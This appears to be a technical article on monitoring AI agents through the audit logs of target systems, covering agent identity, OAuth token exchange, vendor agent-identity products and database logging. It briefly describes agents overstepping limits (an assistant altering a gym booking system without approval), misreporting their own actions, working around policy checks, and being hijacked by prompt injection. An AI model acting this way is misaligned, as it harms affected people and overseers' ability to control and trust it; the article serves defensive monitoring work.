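# Monitoring AI agents through their actions on databases, SaaS applications and APIs

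## How an AI agent gets access to other systems and what those systems record

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and makes calls to outside systems, step by step, to finish a task. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and handle purchasing. Agents do this work in databases, in SaaS applications (software as a service, which a vendor runs and its customers use over the internet) and in systems reached through APIs (application programming interfaces, through which one program sends requests to another). An agent needs credentials to access these systems. The systems can keep an audit log, a record of who did what to which resource and when. Monitoring an agent through its actions means collecting those logs and searching them for signs that the agent, or somebody using its credentials, is doing harm.

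Security teams used audit logs to detect stolen passwords and dishonest employees long before AI agents existed, but an agent's calls are much harder to predict than an ordinary program's. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that an engineer can list an ordinary service's calls by reading its code. An agent's model chooses each action and composes the details of the call while the program runs. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent may try, so a record of what it did matters more than it would for an ordinary program.

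### One call, from the model's output to a changed row

A language model by itself only produces text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its documentation *How tool use works* that "the model never runs anything on its own." Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, defines an agent in its guide *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* as the model plus everything around it that lets it act. The harness is the software that runs the agent. It calls the model, carries out the model's requests to outside systems, feeds the results back and decides when to stop. It usually also writes the agent's own log.

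A hypothetical shop has a customer-support agent that works for 20 staff and handles 400 tickets a day. The agent makes about 12 calls per ticket, or about 4,800 a day, to three target systems: the shop's customer database, a SaaS ticketing system, and a payments API run by another company. The shop's rules allow the agent to read only the record of the customer named on the ticket and to refund up to $100 per ticket.

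Those rules belong to the agent's intended scope, the set of resources and actions that its operator has written down as necessary for its current task. Its granted permissions are wider, because they include everything its credentials allow. In this invented shop, the agent's database account can open any customer's record because the database has no record of which ticket the agent is working on, and the payments credential has no $100 limit.

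A customer reports that a $60 kettle arrived broken. The harness sends the model the ticket and a list of tools with the inputs each one takes. The model outputs a structured request containing the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount, but no money has moved yet. If an outside company hosts the model, that company has already processed the ticket and the request and could keep a record of both.

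The harness parses the request, writes a line in its own log, attaches a credential and sends the call to the payments API. If the credential is a short-lived token, an authorization server issued it earlier and could have logged the issuance. The shop may also require calls to pass through a gateway, which can log, hold or refuse them.

The payments API checks that the credential is valid and permits refunds. It then sends a command to the payments company's database, which changes the order's row from "paid" to "refunded". The API can write an audit entry with the caller, action, order, amount and time, and the database can log the change to the row. The API returns the result to the harness, which passes it to the model. The model then either drafts a reply to the customer or requests another tool.

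For the same refund, the harness's log records the request that the harness sent, and the payments company's log records the change that the company made. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, makes the same distinction between a transcript and an outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The payments company's log is a second record, written by a party that neither the agent nor its harness controls.

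Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. The customer's harness receives only an account of what ran, so the customer has no first-hand record of the execution.

### Credentials and delegated permissions

The payments API receives a request and a credential, but not the ticket or the model's reasoning, so it can attribute the request only to whomever the credential identifies. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, therefore treats the agent as a client application like any other. The server has to determine which agent is calling, or for which user, and what that caller may do.

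A machine identity, also called a non-human identity, is an account or identifier that belongs to software rather than a person. The invented shop could give the support agent its own database account. Entries under that account name would then identify the agent rather than a member of staff.

An API key is a secret string that a service issues and the caller sends with each request. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that a static key does not prove identity, since any person or program that has the key can call the API. Such keys also tend to give access to the whole service rather than one part of it.

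An access token is a short piece of data that an authorization server issues and a caller shows to a system to prove what it may do. Tokens can expire within minutes, which limits the use of a stolen one. But the common type is a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard for using bearer tokens, defines one as a token that anyone who has it can use without proving that they hold a cryptographic key.

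OAuth is a standard that lets a user or company give one application access to another without sharing a password. An OAuth scope is a label attached to a token that permits a class of actions, such as reading tickets or issuing refunds. Scopes are often coarse, so one that permits refunds may not limit the customer or the amount. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that the question with agents is usually about these details, since permission to reach a payments API does not specify which payments the agent may make.

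A delegated permission is authority that a user or organisation has passed to an agent so that it can act for them. The agent can use this authority through delegation, where the target system receives the identities of both the user and the agent, or through impersonation, where the system receives only the user's identity. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, finds that unmodified OAuth encourages operators either to let the agent replay the user's own token or to give it a broad static API key, both of which are bad choices. As a remedy, it describes a token that lists the user and the agent separately.

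Impersonation is common in practice. South reports that target systems often log an agent's call exactly as they would the user's own. If the invented support agent borrowed the token of one of its 20 staff, the payments log would show that employee issuing the agent's refunds, and an investigator would have to start by asking the employee which refunds were their own. Official guidance is still in progress. The page for NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST project on the problem, still had a call for comments in late 2026. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term the page usually uses for AI.

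### Why the target system's record is a strong signal

An agent can do harm by mistake. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-security agency, drew attention to a press report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the gym's booking system without the user's approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. Nobody had attacked the assistant, which was carrying out the user's request.

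An attacker can also make an agent do harm through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read as part of its work. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A support agent is an easy target because strangers write most of what it reads.

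A thief who has the agent's token can call the payments API from any computer, provided the token still works and the API does not restrict where calls come from. The harness never runs, so neither its log nor the model provider's records will include these calls.

To issue a refund, delete a ticket or copy the customer table, an AI agent must call the system that handles it, and that system records the call. The central claim for monitoring agents by their actions is that these records provide strong security signals, because an agent can't harm a target system without going through it and because the agent doesn't write the records.

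The agent's own log has neither advantage. It does not record the thief's actions at all, and in the other cases it is written by the software whose conduct is in doubt. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that a check inside the agent's process fails together with the thing it checks, and that a log is poor evidence in a dispute when the party whose behaviour it documents also writes and stores it. They work for a vendor of agent controls, but their argument does not depend on its product. They state that their paper is not an evaluation, and it does not measure how much harm an independent record would catch. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also warn that agents may misrepresent their own actions, and recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs.

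Wider groups agree that reliable records are needed, but agree less on whose records to use. A consensus report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists auditability among ten principles for managing agents. It describes auditability as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify what an agent did. Another principle is traceable identity, which means being able to establish which agent acted, for whom and with what authorisation.

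The target system's log is independent of the agent only if the operator has not given the agent permission to alter it. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a scenario in which an agent has broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The guidance advises operators to give agents no write access to logs and to hold any request to delete audit records until a person approves it.

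### What the record leaves out

An audit log records what an agent did but not why. The entry for an $80 refund, for example, looks the same whether the customer's kettle was broken, the model misread the ticket, or the ticket contained hidden instructions. To the extent that the reason can be recovered, it is in the ticket and in the model's output, which the harness holds. Investigators therefore still need the agent's own log, even though it is weak evidence. Running the agent again is a poor substitute, because the same prompt can lead to different actions.

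Another Australian Signals Directorate scenario, involving a procurement agent, is a harder case for the central claim. A company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and then changes contracts and approves payments. The guidance notes that the resulting audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection", because every action ran under a trusted identity. The log entries are accurate, so someone can find the problem only by comparing them with facts from outside the log, such as whether there was an order behind the payment. For the invented support agent, the equivalent fact is the ticket.

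The other main limit is time. The gym's assistant could not restore the customer it had removed from the waiting list, and a log entry about the removal would not have restored the customer's place either. Oswal and Cadeddu hold that a decision about an action is a control only if it comes before the action takes effect, and that a later decision is just a report. A person who spent one minute on each of the support agent's 4,800 daily calls would need 80 hours to review one day's calls, so detection has to run automatically. Even then, it comes after at least one call has gone through.

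How much this matters depends on the harm. Copying a large customer table one record at a time takes many calls, so an alert after the first fifty can still protect the rest. A mistaken refund can be recovered, with some loss of goodwill. A single command that deletes a table with no backup finishes before any alert, so it has to be prevented by narrower permissions or a gateway that holds the call.

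### Three kinds of signal

The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that an agent with more rights than its function needs may read or change data without authorisation, delete critical records, or raise the privileges of other agents. NIST similarly describes agents that use unexpected data, delete whole datasets, or find forgotten credentials and use them to gain access. These dangers produce three kinds of signal, which require different evidence.

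Access outside the intended scope means that the agent reads or acts on something its credential allows but its current task does not need. For example, the hypothetical support agent opens another customer's record while working on one customer's ticket. The database permits the read and logs it as an ordinary success, so the problem shows up only when the log is compared with the ticket.

Harmful changes to sensitive data are edits, deletions or transactions that damage information the company depends on or lose it money. A $900 refund is one example, and it also exceeds the agent's $100 limit. But changes within the limit can also do harm. For example, 300 refunds of $95 each would cost the shop $28,500. The size, number and reversibility of the changes therefore matter, as well as whether any of them breaks the limit.

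A gain in privilege is any event that lets the agent's identity, or whoever is using it, do more than before. The agent might receive a new role, create an API key, obtain a token with wider scopes or read another account's password from a file. Such an event may do no immediate harm, so a monitor that detects it can give warning before any damage occurs.

One attack can produce all of these signals. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company runs an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up account information. The company adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing it thoroughly, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on old authorisation decisions and can now call sensitive account-management functions that it doesn't need for sorting tickets. The attacker then moves to neighbouring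 agents that handle billing and refunds, gains their privileges, and manipulates payments. The evidence would be in the logs of several systems, under the identities of more than one agent.

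## Choosing an identity for the agent that logs can tell apart from its user

A target system can log only the identities that come with a call. The credential an operator picks for the agent therefore determines whether a payments log, for example, will name the agent, an employee, both or neither, and operators often don't notice this. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) reports that teams consistently fail to work out whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's delegated permissions or a mix of the two. Microsoft doesn't quantify this claim, and it sells a product for the problem.

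### Four credentials for the same refund

In the invented shop, a support employee named Maria has the ticket about the broken kettle, and the agent refunds the $60 for her. Depending on which credential the harness sends, the payments company could write any of these invented log entries:

| Credential | Entry in the payments log |
|---|---|
| Maria's own token | `14:02:11 refund order=7731 amount=60 user=maria` |
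| Shared service account or static API key | `14:02:11 refund order=7731 amount=60 caller=shop-integration` |
| The agent's own identity | `14:02:11 refund order=7731 amount=60 caller=support-agent` |
| Delegated token naming both | `14:02:11 refund order=7731 amount=60 user=maria actor=support-agent` |

An agent that uses Maria's token impersonates her, so if it starts issuing hundreds of refunds, she appears to be stealing. Lending the agent her token is defensible when she starts the task, watches it and approves each step, because she answers for the result anyway. It is much harder to defend when the agent works through tickets while she is away.

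Some operators instead create an ordinary employee account for the agent. Microsoft advises against this in its own directory because sign-in policies written for people don't apply correctly to agents, detection of risky accounts works less well, and routine access reviews can wrongly remove the agent's access.

A shared service account leaves an even less useful log entry. In the invented shop, "shop-integration" could be the support agent, a second agent or the nightly accounting job. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static API keys an antipattern for agent identity. Such keys don't prove who is calling, usually last a long time and are laborious to replace. A static key is defensible when the target system accepts nothing else. In that case, the shop should give each agent its own key and send the calls through a gateway that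 records the employee and the ticket. With one key per agent, the entry at least points to one piece of software, though a thief with the key would leave the same entry.

The agent's own identity is the natural choice when the agent works without a user, as when it works through the night's tickets. When there is a user, this choice has two drawbacks. The log omits Maria, so an investigator has to find her through the ticket. The payments API also checks only the agent's permissions, so a new employee who isn't allowed to issue refunds could have the agent issue one. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which somebody uses a program that has more rights than they do.

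A delegated token suits work that a particular user has asked for. The payments API can check and log both the user's identity and the agent's. Delegated tokens take more setup, because the authorization server has to issue them and the target system has to read them. The resulting log entry shows that an authorization server accepted the agent as acting for Maria, but it doesn't prove that she wanted the refund.

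### How token exchange works

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a method for obtaining delegated tokens. A program sends an authorization server a request containing one token and receives a different one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, published the method in January 2020. For now, we assume that the payments company accepts tokens from the shop's authorization server.

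Maria first signs in to the shop's support software, which obtains a token with her as its subject. The token's named fields, called claims, can include "may_act", which names the support agent as a party allowed to act for Maria. The agent has a separate token for its own identity.

When the agent is about to issue the refund, the harness sends both tokens to the authorization server, Maria's in the "subject_token" parameter and the agent's in "actor_token". The harness also states each token's type. It can name the system where it will use the new token and request a particular scope, such as creating refunds.

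The server normally authenticates the program making the request, validates both tokens and applies its own policy, which can take "may_act" into account. Jones and colleagues warn against skipping authentication, because anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for others.

If the checks succeed, the server returns a new token and its lifetime. In one of the standard's examples, the token lasts a minute. The harness attaches the new token to the refund request, and the payments API reads it, decides whether to allow the refund and writes its log entry.

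The "actor_token" parameter is optional. Without it, the server has only Maria's token to work from and can't express delegation, so it issues a token that has Maria as its subject and names no actor, which is impersonation. Even when the harness sends both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new one names both parties. A company can therefore adopt token exchange and still get logs that name only its employees. The simplest way to check is to decode an issued token and see whether it names the agent.

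If the harness lists two scopes and two target systems in one request, it is asking for both scopes at both systems. Jones and colleagues advise keeping requests narrow, particularly in the number of target systems. If the support agent requests a separate token for each system, a thief who steals the ticketing token can't use it to issue refunds.

### Reading a decoded token

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a format that a receiving system can decode and check for itself. This is an invented token for the kettle refund, after decoding:

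```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://api.payments.example",
  "exp": 1796134020,
  "sub": "maria@shop.example",
  "client_id": "support-platform",
  "scope": "refunds.create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "support-agent"
  }
}
```

The first three claims give the issuer, the intended recipient and the expiry time. The expiry time is 14:07 UTC on December 1, 2026, written as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. "sub" identifies the subject, the person whose authority the agent is using, here Maria. "client_id" identifies the software that requested the token, which is registered with the authorization server. Here it is a platform on which the shop runs several agents. "act" identifies the actor, the party now using Maria's authority.

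The chain can grow. Suppose the agent calls a separate refund tool, and the tool exchanges the token it received for one of its own. The new token's "act" claim could look like this:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "refund-tool",
  "act": {
    "sub": "support-agent"
  }
}
```

The outermost entry identifies the current actor, and the deeper ones identify earlier actors. Jones and colleagues require the receiving system to base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. The payments API can therefore check whether the refund tool may create refunds for Maria, but the support agent's presence in a deeper entry must not affect the decision.

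The evidence for an earlier actor is also weaker. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes common rules for these chains. Under these rules, an inner entry is backed only by the signature of whoever issued the latest token, and a server may copy the entry without checking each earlier step. If a careless or compromised server inserted a false name, the payments company could not tell from the token alone.

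A log should still include the inner entries. In this example, "support-agent" is the only sign in the payments log that an AI agent was involved in the refund. The standard's restriction applies to access decisions, so a security team can still write alerts that use the whole chain.

### Where the IETF drafts put the agent

A draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at six companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a model of the parts a company needs rather than a product. WIMSE, an IETF working group on workload identity, adopted the draft in 2026, and it is still work in progress. The draft defines no new protocols. In IDPro's *Assembly Required*, one of its co-authors explains that new proposals kept reinventing what existing standards already did, and that the problem was "an assembly gap".

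AIMS treats an agent as a workload, the usual term for a running piece of software that needs an identity. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as the identity exists. The identifier can be a SPIFFE ID, a web-like address from a widely used scheme for naming software, such as `spiffe://shop.example/support-agent`. The agent proves that it owns the identifier with a cryptographic credential that must expire and should be short-lived. Kasselman and colleagues also forbid letting the language model access credentials, so that a prompt injection can't get the model to reveal them.

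In access tokens, AIMS puts the agent in "client_id" and the user in "sub". The target system has to consider both when deciding whether to allow a call, and the draft's minimum audit record includes both. This arrangement can work without an "act" claim. In the invented token, "client_id" would be "support-agent" and "sub" would still be Maria.

McGuinness objects to inferring the actor from "client_id", because the claim identifies a registration and one registration can cover several agents. The inference also fails when a call passes through intermediate services or crosses from one organisation to another. In the invented shop, the support agent and a purchasing agent could both appear as "support-platform". Registering each agent separately would tell them apart in direct calls within the shop, but registration alone can't identify both the refund tool and the agent that called it.

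The Actor Profile would therefore name the actor explicitly in "act", whatever the type of token. Each actor would have a name and the issuer or namespace in which that name has meaning, since two companies might each have a "support-agent". Another claim, "sub_profile", would classify an actor as an AI agent, a service or something else, so a security team could search for everything AI agents did without maintaining a list of their names. If a chain of actors grows too long, the server must reject the request rather than drop earlier actors. The Actor Profile leaves each company to decide which agents may act for which users. It is one person's draft, and the April version was due to expire on November 1, 2026. A shop can't assume that its payments company supports any of it.

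Other proposals address the weak evidence for earlier actors. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli, 2026) defines six ways to carry a chain. Three use "declared" chains and three use "verified" ones, and the options in each group differ in how much of the chain they disclose.

A "client_id" does not identify which copy of an agent acted. If the shop runs ten copies of the support agent and a malicious ticket misleads one of them, all ten have the same "client_id". McGuinness, in *Client instances are actors not new clients*, argues that target systems need the identity of the specific running process. An IETF draft on agent instances would add that identity to tokens, and would give the authorization server details of the platform, model and runtime environment. An investigator could then search for only the refunds that the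 misled copy issued.

### Carrying the identity through other systems

A refund usually passes through several small services inside the payments company. If each service passes the original access token to the next, an attacker who finds the token in a log file or crash dump can use it to request a new, larger refund. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a short-lived transaction token, which is tied to one transaction and its details, such as the amount. The transaction token carries the identities and a unique transaction number from service to service, and it doesn't work as an access token.

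The shop and the payments company will normally have different authorization servers, not the shared one assumed earlier. The agent therefore exchanges its current token at the shop's server for a signed cross-domain grant, then exchanges that grant at the payments company's server for an access token that the payments API accepts. In a variant for businesses with many SaaS products, all the servers trust one identity provider, so Maria doesn't have to sign in again for each product.

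The agent's name can be lost at this boundary because the second server writes a new token. McGuinness notes that the variant allows the agent's own token as an input but leaves it to later specifications to define how to check delegation and what "act" claim should result. Until the companies agree on how to handle delegation, the shop could send both names and the payments company could issue a token with only Maria's.

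### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft's Entra ID keeps a directory of a company's users and software and issues their tokens. Its system for agents, Entra Agent ID, became generally available in April 2026, according to Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's release note.

Microsoft's system separates an agent's credentials from its permissions. A company creates one or more agent identities from a template called an agent identity blueprint. The blueprint holds the credentials, and the agent identities have none of their own. When an agent needs a token, its blueprint authenticates and obtains one for it. The agent then acts with its identity's own permissions and any inherited from the blueprint.

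Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) warns that, in this design, a stolen blueprint credential may compromise every agent identity made from that blueprint. It would also undermine attribution, because the thief could obtain tokens in the name of any of those agents. If the invented shop used one blueprint for its support and purchasing agents, a thief could make malicious actions appear in the logs under either agent's identity.

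An agent can obtain access in three ways, called flows. In the autonomous flow, it acts under its own identity. In the second, it uses an agent's user account, an optional account paired with a single agent identity. This account is for systems that require a user with a mailbox or calendar. In the third, the agent acts on behalf of a human who has signed in.

Microsoft puts the agent identity in a claim called "azp" or "appid" in all three flows. The subject, which is in "oid", changes between flows. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas, writing for the security vendor Semperis, ran each flow in a test directory, and the decoded tokens matched this description.

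In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber found that Microsoft's logs have no field that identifies which flow took place. An analyst has to infer it from the table that holds the sign-in event and from two fields describing the agent and the subject. The agent field has the value "agenticAppInstance" in every case.

| Flow | Subject of the token | Sign-in table | Value of the subject field |
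|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Agent identity | Service principals (software accounts) | Not needed |
| Agent's user account | The agent's own user account | Non-interactive users | `agentIDuser` |
| On behalf of a user | Human user | Non-interactive users | `notAgentic` |

The last value, "notAgentic", means that the subject is a person, even though an agent made the request. An analyst who filtered out every event containing that word would discard the events in which agents used people's authority. Microsoft also records the administration of agents under its older categories. For example, creating a user account for an agent appears in the audit log as "Add user", and only a separate field for the agent's type distinguishes it from creating an employee's account.

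Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes the on-behalf-of flow, which resembles token exchange but uses a different OAuth request. Maria signs in to an application and gets a token addressed to the blueprint. The application passes this token to the blueprint, which presents its own credential, names the agent identity to use, and receives an intermediate token. The agent identity submits the intermediate token together with Maria's. Entra checks that both belong to the same blueprint and issues a token for the target system. Maria is the subject of that token and the agent is in "azp" or "appid", so a rule that checks "act" for the agent would not find it.

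In this flow the agent's effective permissions are the intersection of its own permissions and the user's. If the support agent may read tickets and issue refunds, and a new employee may read tickets and edit product pages, the agent can only read tickets on that employee's behalf. This prevents the confused deputy problem, but it doesn't confine the agent to its task. If Maria and the agent may both open any customer's record, the agent can still open records that have nothing to do with the ticket when it acts for her.

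The autonomous flow has no user whose permissions could limit the agent. Microsoft partly compensates by barring agents from some powerful roles and permissions, including the Global Administrator role and full control of user accounts.

Graeber, writing on the site of the security company Red Canary, also showed what a target system logs under the third flow. In an incident staged on May 8, 2026, an agent sent an email to an outside address on Graeber's behalf. The log entry from Exchange, Microsoft's email system, contained the agent's identifier, its blueprint's identifier and Graeber's user name. A widely used product thus produced the fourth kind of entry in the invented payments log. Microsoft makes both the directory and the email system, though, so the test doesn't show that another company's SaaS application would log all three details.

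### Amazon's approach

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers similar functions in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. Its directory gives each agent a unique identity. In April 2026 AWS added token exchange (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange*, 2026). A developer can exchange a user's token for a narrower one that carries both the user's identity and the agent's and is addressed to a single target system. Unlike Microsoft's flow, this exchange follows the standard by Jones and colleagues.

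A single agent can use several kinds of credential. In an example on the AWS security blog, an agent searches internal documents under its own AWS role, reads a database with temporary credentials tagged for the user, and gets outside data through token exchange. An investigator tracing one employee's question would have to look for the agent's role in one log and for the employee in another.

Operators also have to configure the agent to pass along the user's identity. Teleport, which sells access-control software, describes what happens on AgentCore without this step. A user asks an agent to list some storage folders, and CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records the request under a generic name such as "agentcore-bot". Teleport has an interest in making the default look bad, but CloudTrail can't record a user whose identity never reached AWS.

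### Where attribution is lost

One common reason logs don't show who acted is that a tool forwards the token it received. The target system then gets a credential issued for an earlier step, so its logs don't show that the tool was involved. If the token was originally the user's, they don't show the agent either. Kasselman and colleagues call forwarding by tools an antipattern because it makes tokens easier to steal and helps an attacker move from one system to another.

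AWS's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* is more permissive. It accepts direct forwarding for an agent that serves a single customer organisation, if the incoming token is already addressed to the target system. That condition ensures that the call will work, but it doesn't help distinguish the agent from the user in the log, because the authorization server issued the token before the agent became involved. The stricter advice is therefore better for monitoring.

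Another cause is a target system that logs only one name per action. Even if the shop sends a correct delegated token, a payments API that logs only the subject will record `user=maria`, just as it would if Maria had lent the agent her own token. The shop can test for this by having the agent issue one small refund and asking the payments company for the log entry.

If the entry has room for only one name, the agent's is usually the better choice. The ticket already shows that Maria was responsible, but if the entry named her, nothing outside the shop's own systems would show that an agent had acted. Using the agent's name would lose the protection of the intersection between the agent's permissions and Maria's, so a gateway would have to check that Maria was allowed to issue the refund.

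Static keys are probably the most common cause, at least among the tools that developers publish for agents. Many of these tools are servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and data. IAMDevBox, in *IETF AIMS*, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static API keys and 8.5% used OAuth. IAMDevBox doesn't say who did the analysis or paid for it. The figures also give a server that nobody runs the same weight as one that thousands of companies depend on. If the figures are roughly right, most of these servers can't use the delegated tokens described here until somebody rewrites how they authenticate. Until then, the target system's log will usually show at most the name of a key, which identifies an agent only if no other program uses that key.

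## Collecting and joining the logs of databases, SaaS applications and APIs

Even a log entry that names the agent usually lacks most of the facts needed to judge the agent's action. In the invented shop, the payments log records that the support agent refunded $60 on order 7731 for Maria at 14:02:11. It doesn't record which ticket led to the refund, or whether the customer on that ticket had placed the order. Those facts are in other logs, which other programs write in their own formats. The security team has to collect these logs and match their entries before it can judge the refund.

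### Four places to observe an agent

| Place | What it records | What it misses | What can be stopped there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's prompts and outputs | The ticket, the model's stated reasons and the calls it requested | Whether a call ran and what it changed; a thief's use of the agent's token | A requested call, if a filter checks the output before the harness acts on it |
| The harness log | Calls sent, results, retries and approvals | Calls made outside the harness; anything a faulty or compromised harness omits | A call the harness declines to send, as long as the harness itself is sound |
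| A gateway | Calls that pass through it, with their details | Calls that take another route; changes inside the target system | Any call that passes through it |
| The target system's audit log | Actions on that system by any caller | The reason for an action, and often its details | Nothing, though the system can refuse calls that exceed the granted permissions |

Investigators need an agent's prompts and outputs to find out why it acted, but they have to check any reason stated in the outputs as they would any other claim.

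The harness log is most useful for reconstructing what came before an action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose email fails a policy check. The agent changes the email, tries again and gets a person's approval. A mail server would log only one normal email. Without a record of the failed attempt and the approval, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied with the policy or found a way around it.

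A gateway can hold a call while it checks the details. Nian and colleagues found that checking actions before they ran, and keeping a tamper-evident record of them, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action. At that rate, the hypothetical support agent's 4,800 daily calls would take about 40 seconds longer in total, so delay is a weak reason to do without a gateway. The gateway's position matters more, because a gateway between the agent and its tools records a request to look up a customer but none of the database queries the tool then runs.

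The target system's log covers calls made with the agent's stolen credentials as well as the agent's own calls. In their IETF draft *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that services record each request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent." They acknowledge that their design can't help if the service itself refuses to record what happened.

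A company that can't set up all four at once should probably start with the target systems' logs, because many of these already exist and they don't depend on the agent's honesty. It should add a gateway early for irreversible actions. It will need the prompts and the harness log once someone has to explain an alert.

### What an audit record should contain

The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires audit events to record at least seven things. The values here are invented ones for the kettle refund:

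| Required by the draft | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | `spiffe://shop.example/support-agent` |
| User or system that delegated authority, if any | `maria@shop.example` |
| Resource or tool | Payments API |
| Action requested and authorization decision | Create refund; allowed |
| Time and a transaction or request correlation identifier | 14:02:11; `T-20418` |
| Posture assessment or risk state that influenced the decision | Approved software version |
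| Remediation or revocation events and their cause | None |

A posture assessment checks the state of the agent's software and surroundings. A correlation identifier is a value that several systems record for the same piece of work, so an investigator can match their log entries.

This record satisfies the draft, but it lacks the amount and the order number. A $900 refund on someone else's order would produce the same seven values. Zhao (2026) objects in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the seven fields omit the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. The sample action record in Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft likewise records that an agent created a calendar event, but not when the event takes place or who is invited.

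Nian and colleagues call an action "covered" if it appears in the log and "recoverable" if the log has enough detail to reconstruct it. A database call logged without its query is covered but not recoverable. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events are logged. The invented shop's $100 refund limit is a rule of this kind.

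The arguments differ from tool to tool, so a general standard can't list them all, but it could require each system to log those that determine the effect. Zhao proposes adding these to the minimum. This would suit the purpose of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which also requires enough monitoring to reconstruct an agent's behaviour afterwards. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which will apply to some high-risk uses from December 2027, requires systems to allow automatic logging. But Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

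Logging every argument would create a new risk, because the log would contain customers' addresses and complaints. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), recommends recording tool inputs with sensitive fields redacted, along with outputs, policy decisions and the state of the delegation chain. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest referring to a tool's output by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. For access tokens, Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging only an identifier or a hash.

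Logging a hash of an attachment instead of its contents lets an investigator check whether two systems handled the same file, without having to read it. Refund amounts shouldn't be hashed. There are only 100,000 possible amounts up to $1,000, so anyone could hash them all and look for a match, and an alert rule can't compare a hash with a $100 limit. The shop in the example should therefore log the amount and order number in full and leave out the text of the customer's complaint.

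### Databases

pgAudit is an audit logging extension for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. pgAudit's *Open Source PostgreSQL Audit Logging* describes two modes, session and object logging, which both write to PostgreSQL's ordinary log. According to a glossary by Gold Lapel, session logging captures every statement in the classes an administrator has chosen, while object logging captures statements that touch particular tables.

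AWS's *Reference for the pgAudit extension* lists the classes of statements that pgAudit can log as read, write, function, role, ddl and misc. The read class includes the queries an agent uses to open customer records. Write covers changes to rows, role covers grants and changes to accounts, and ddl covers commands that create, alter or delete tables. A company that logs only the write class to save space will have no record of an agent copying the customer table.

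When the invented support agent opens a customer's record, pgAudit could write this entry:

```
AUDIT: SESSION,1,1,READ,SELECT,,,SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id = $1,<not logged>
```

The `$1` is a placeholder for the customer's number, which the program sends separately as a parameter. pgAudit records parameters only if an administrator turns that option on. Without it, the entry shows that the agent opened a customer's record but not whose, so nobody can check it against the customer on the ticket. Administrators can apply pgAudit's settings to a single database account, so if the agent has its own account, the shop can log all its reads and parameters without doing the same for every other program.

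The entry doesn't contain the account's name either. PostgreSQL can put the time, the account and other details at the start of each log line, but an administrator has to choose which to include.

#### Connection pools

Opening a database connection takes time and memory, so many companies put a connection pool between their programs and the database. The pool keeps a small number of connections open for the programs to share. PgBouncer is a common one for PostgreSQL. Arch Linux's *PGBOUNCER.INI(5)*, a copy of the PgBouncer manual, describes modes that determine when a connection becomes free for another client. In session mode, the default, the connection becomes free when the client disconnects. In transaction mode, it becomes free after each transaction, a group of commands that the database carries out as a unit.

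Pooling works best when all the callers use the same database account, because the pool can then lend any connection to any caller. However, the audit log then shows the same account name for the support agent, the website and the accounting job. Separate accounts solve this problem, and the invented shop could easily give one to its agent. A separate account for every person the agent might act for would work for 20 staff but not for a million customers.

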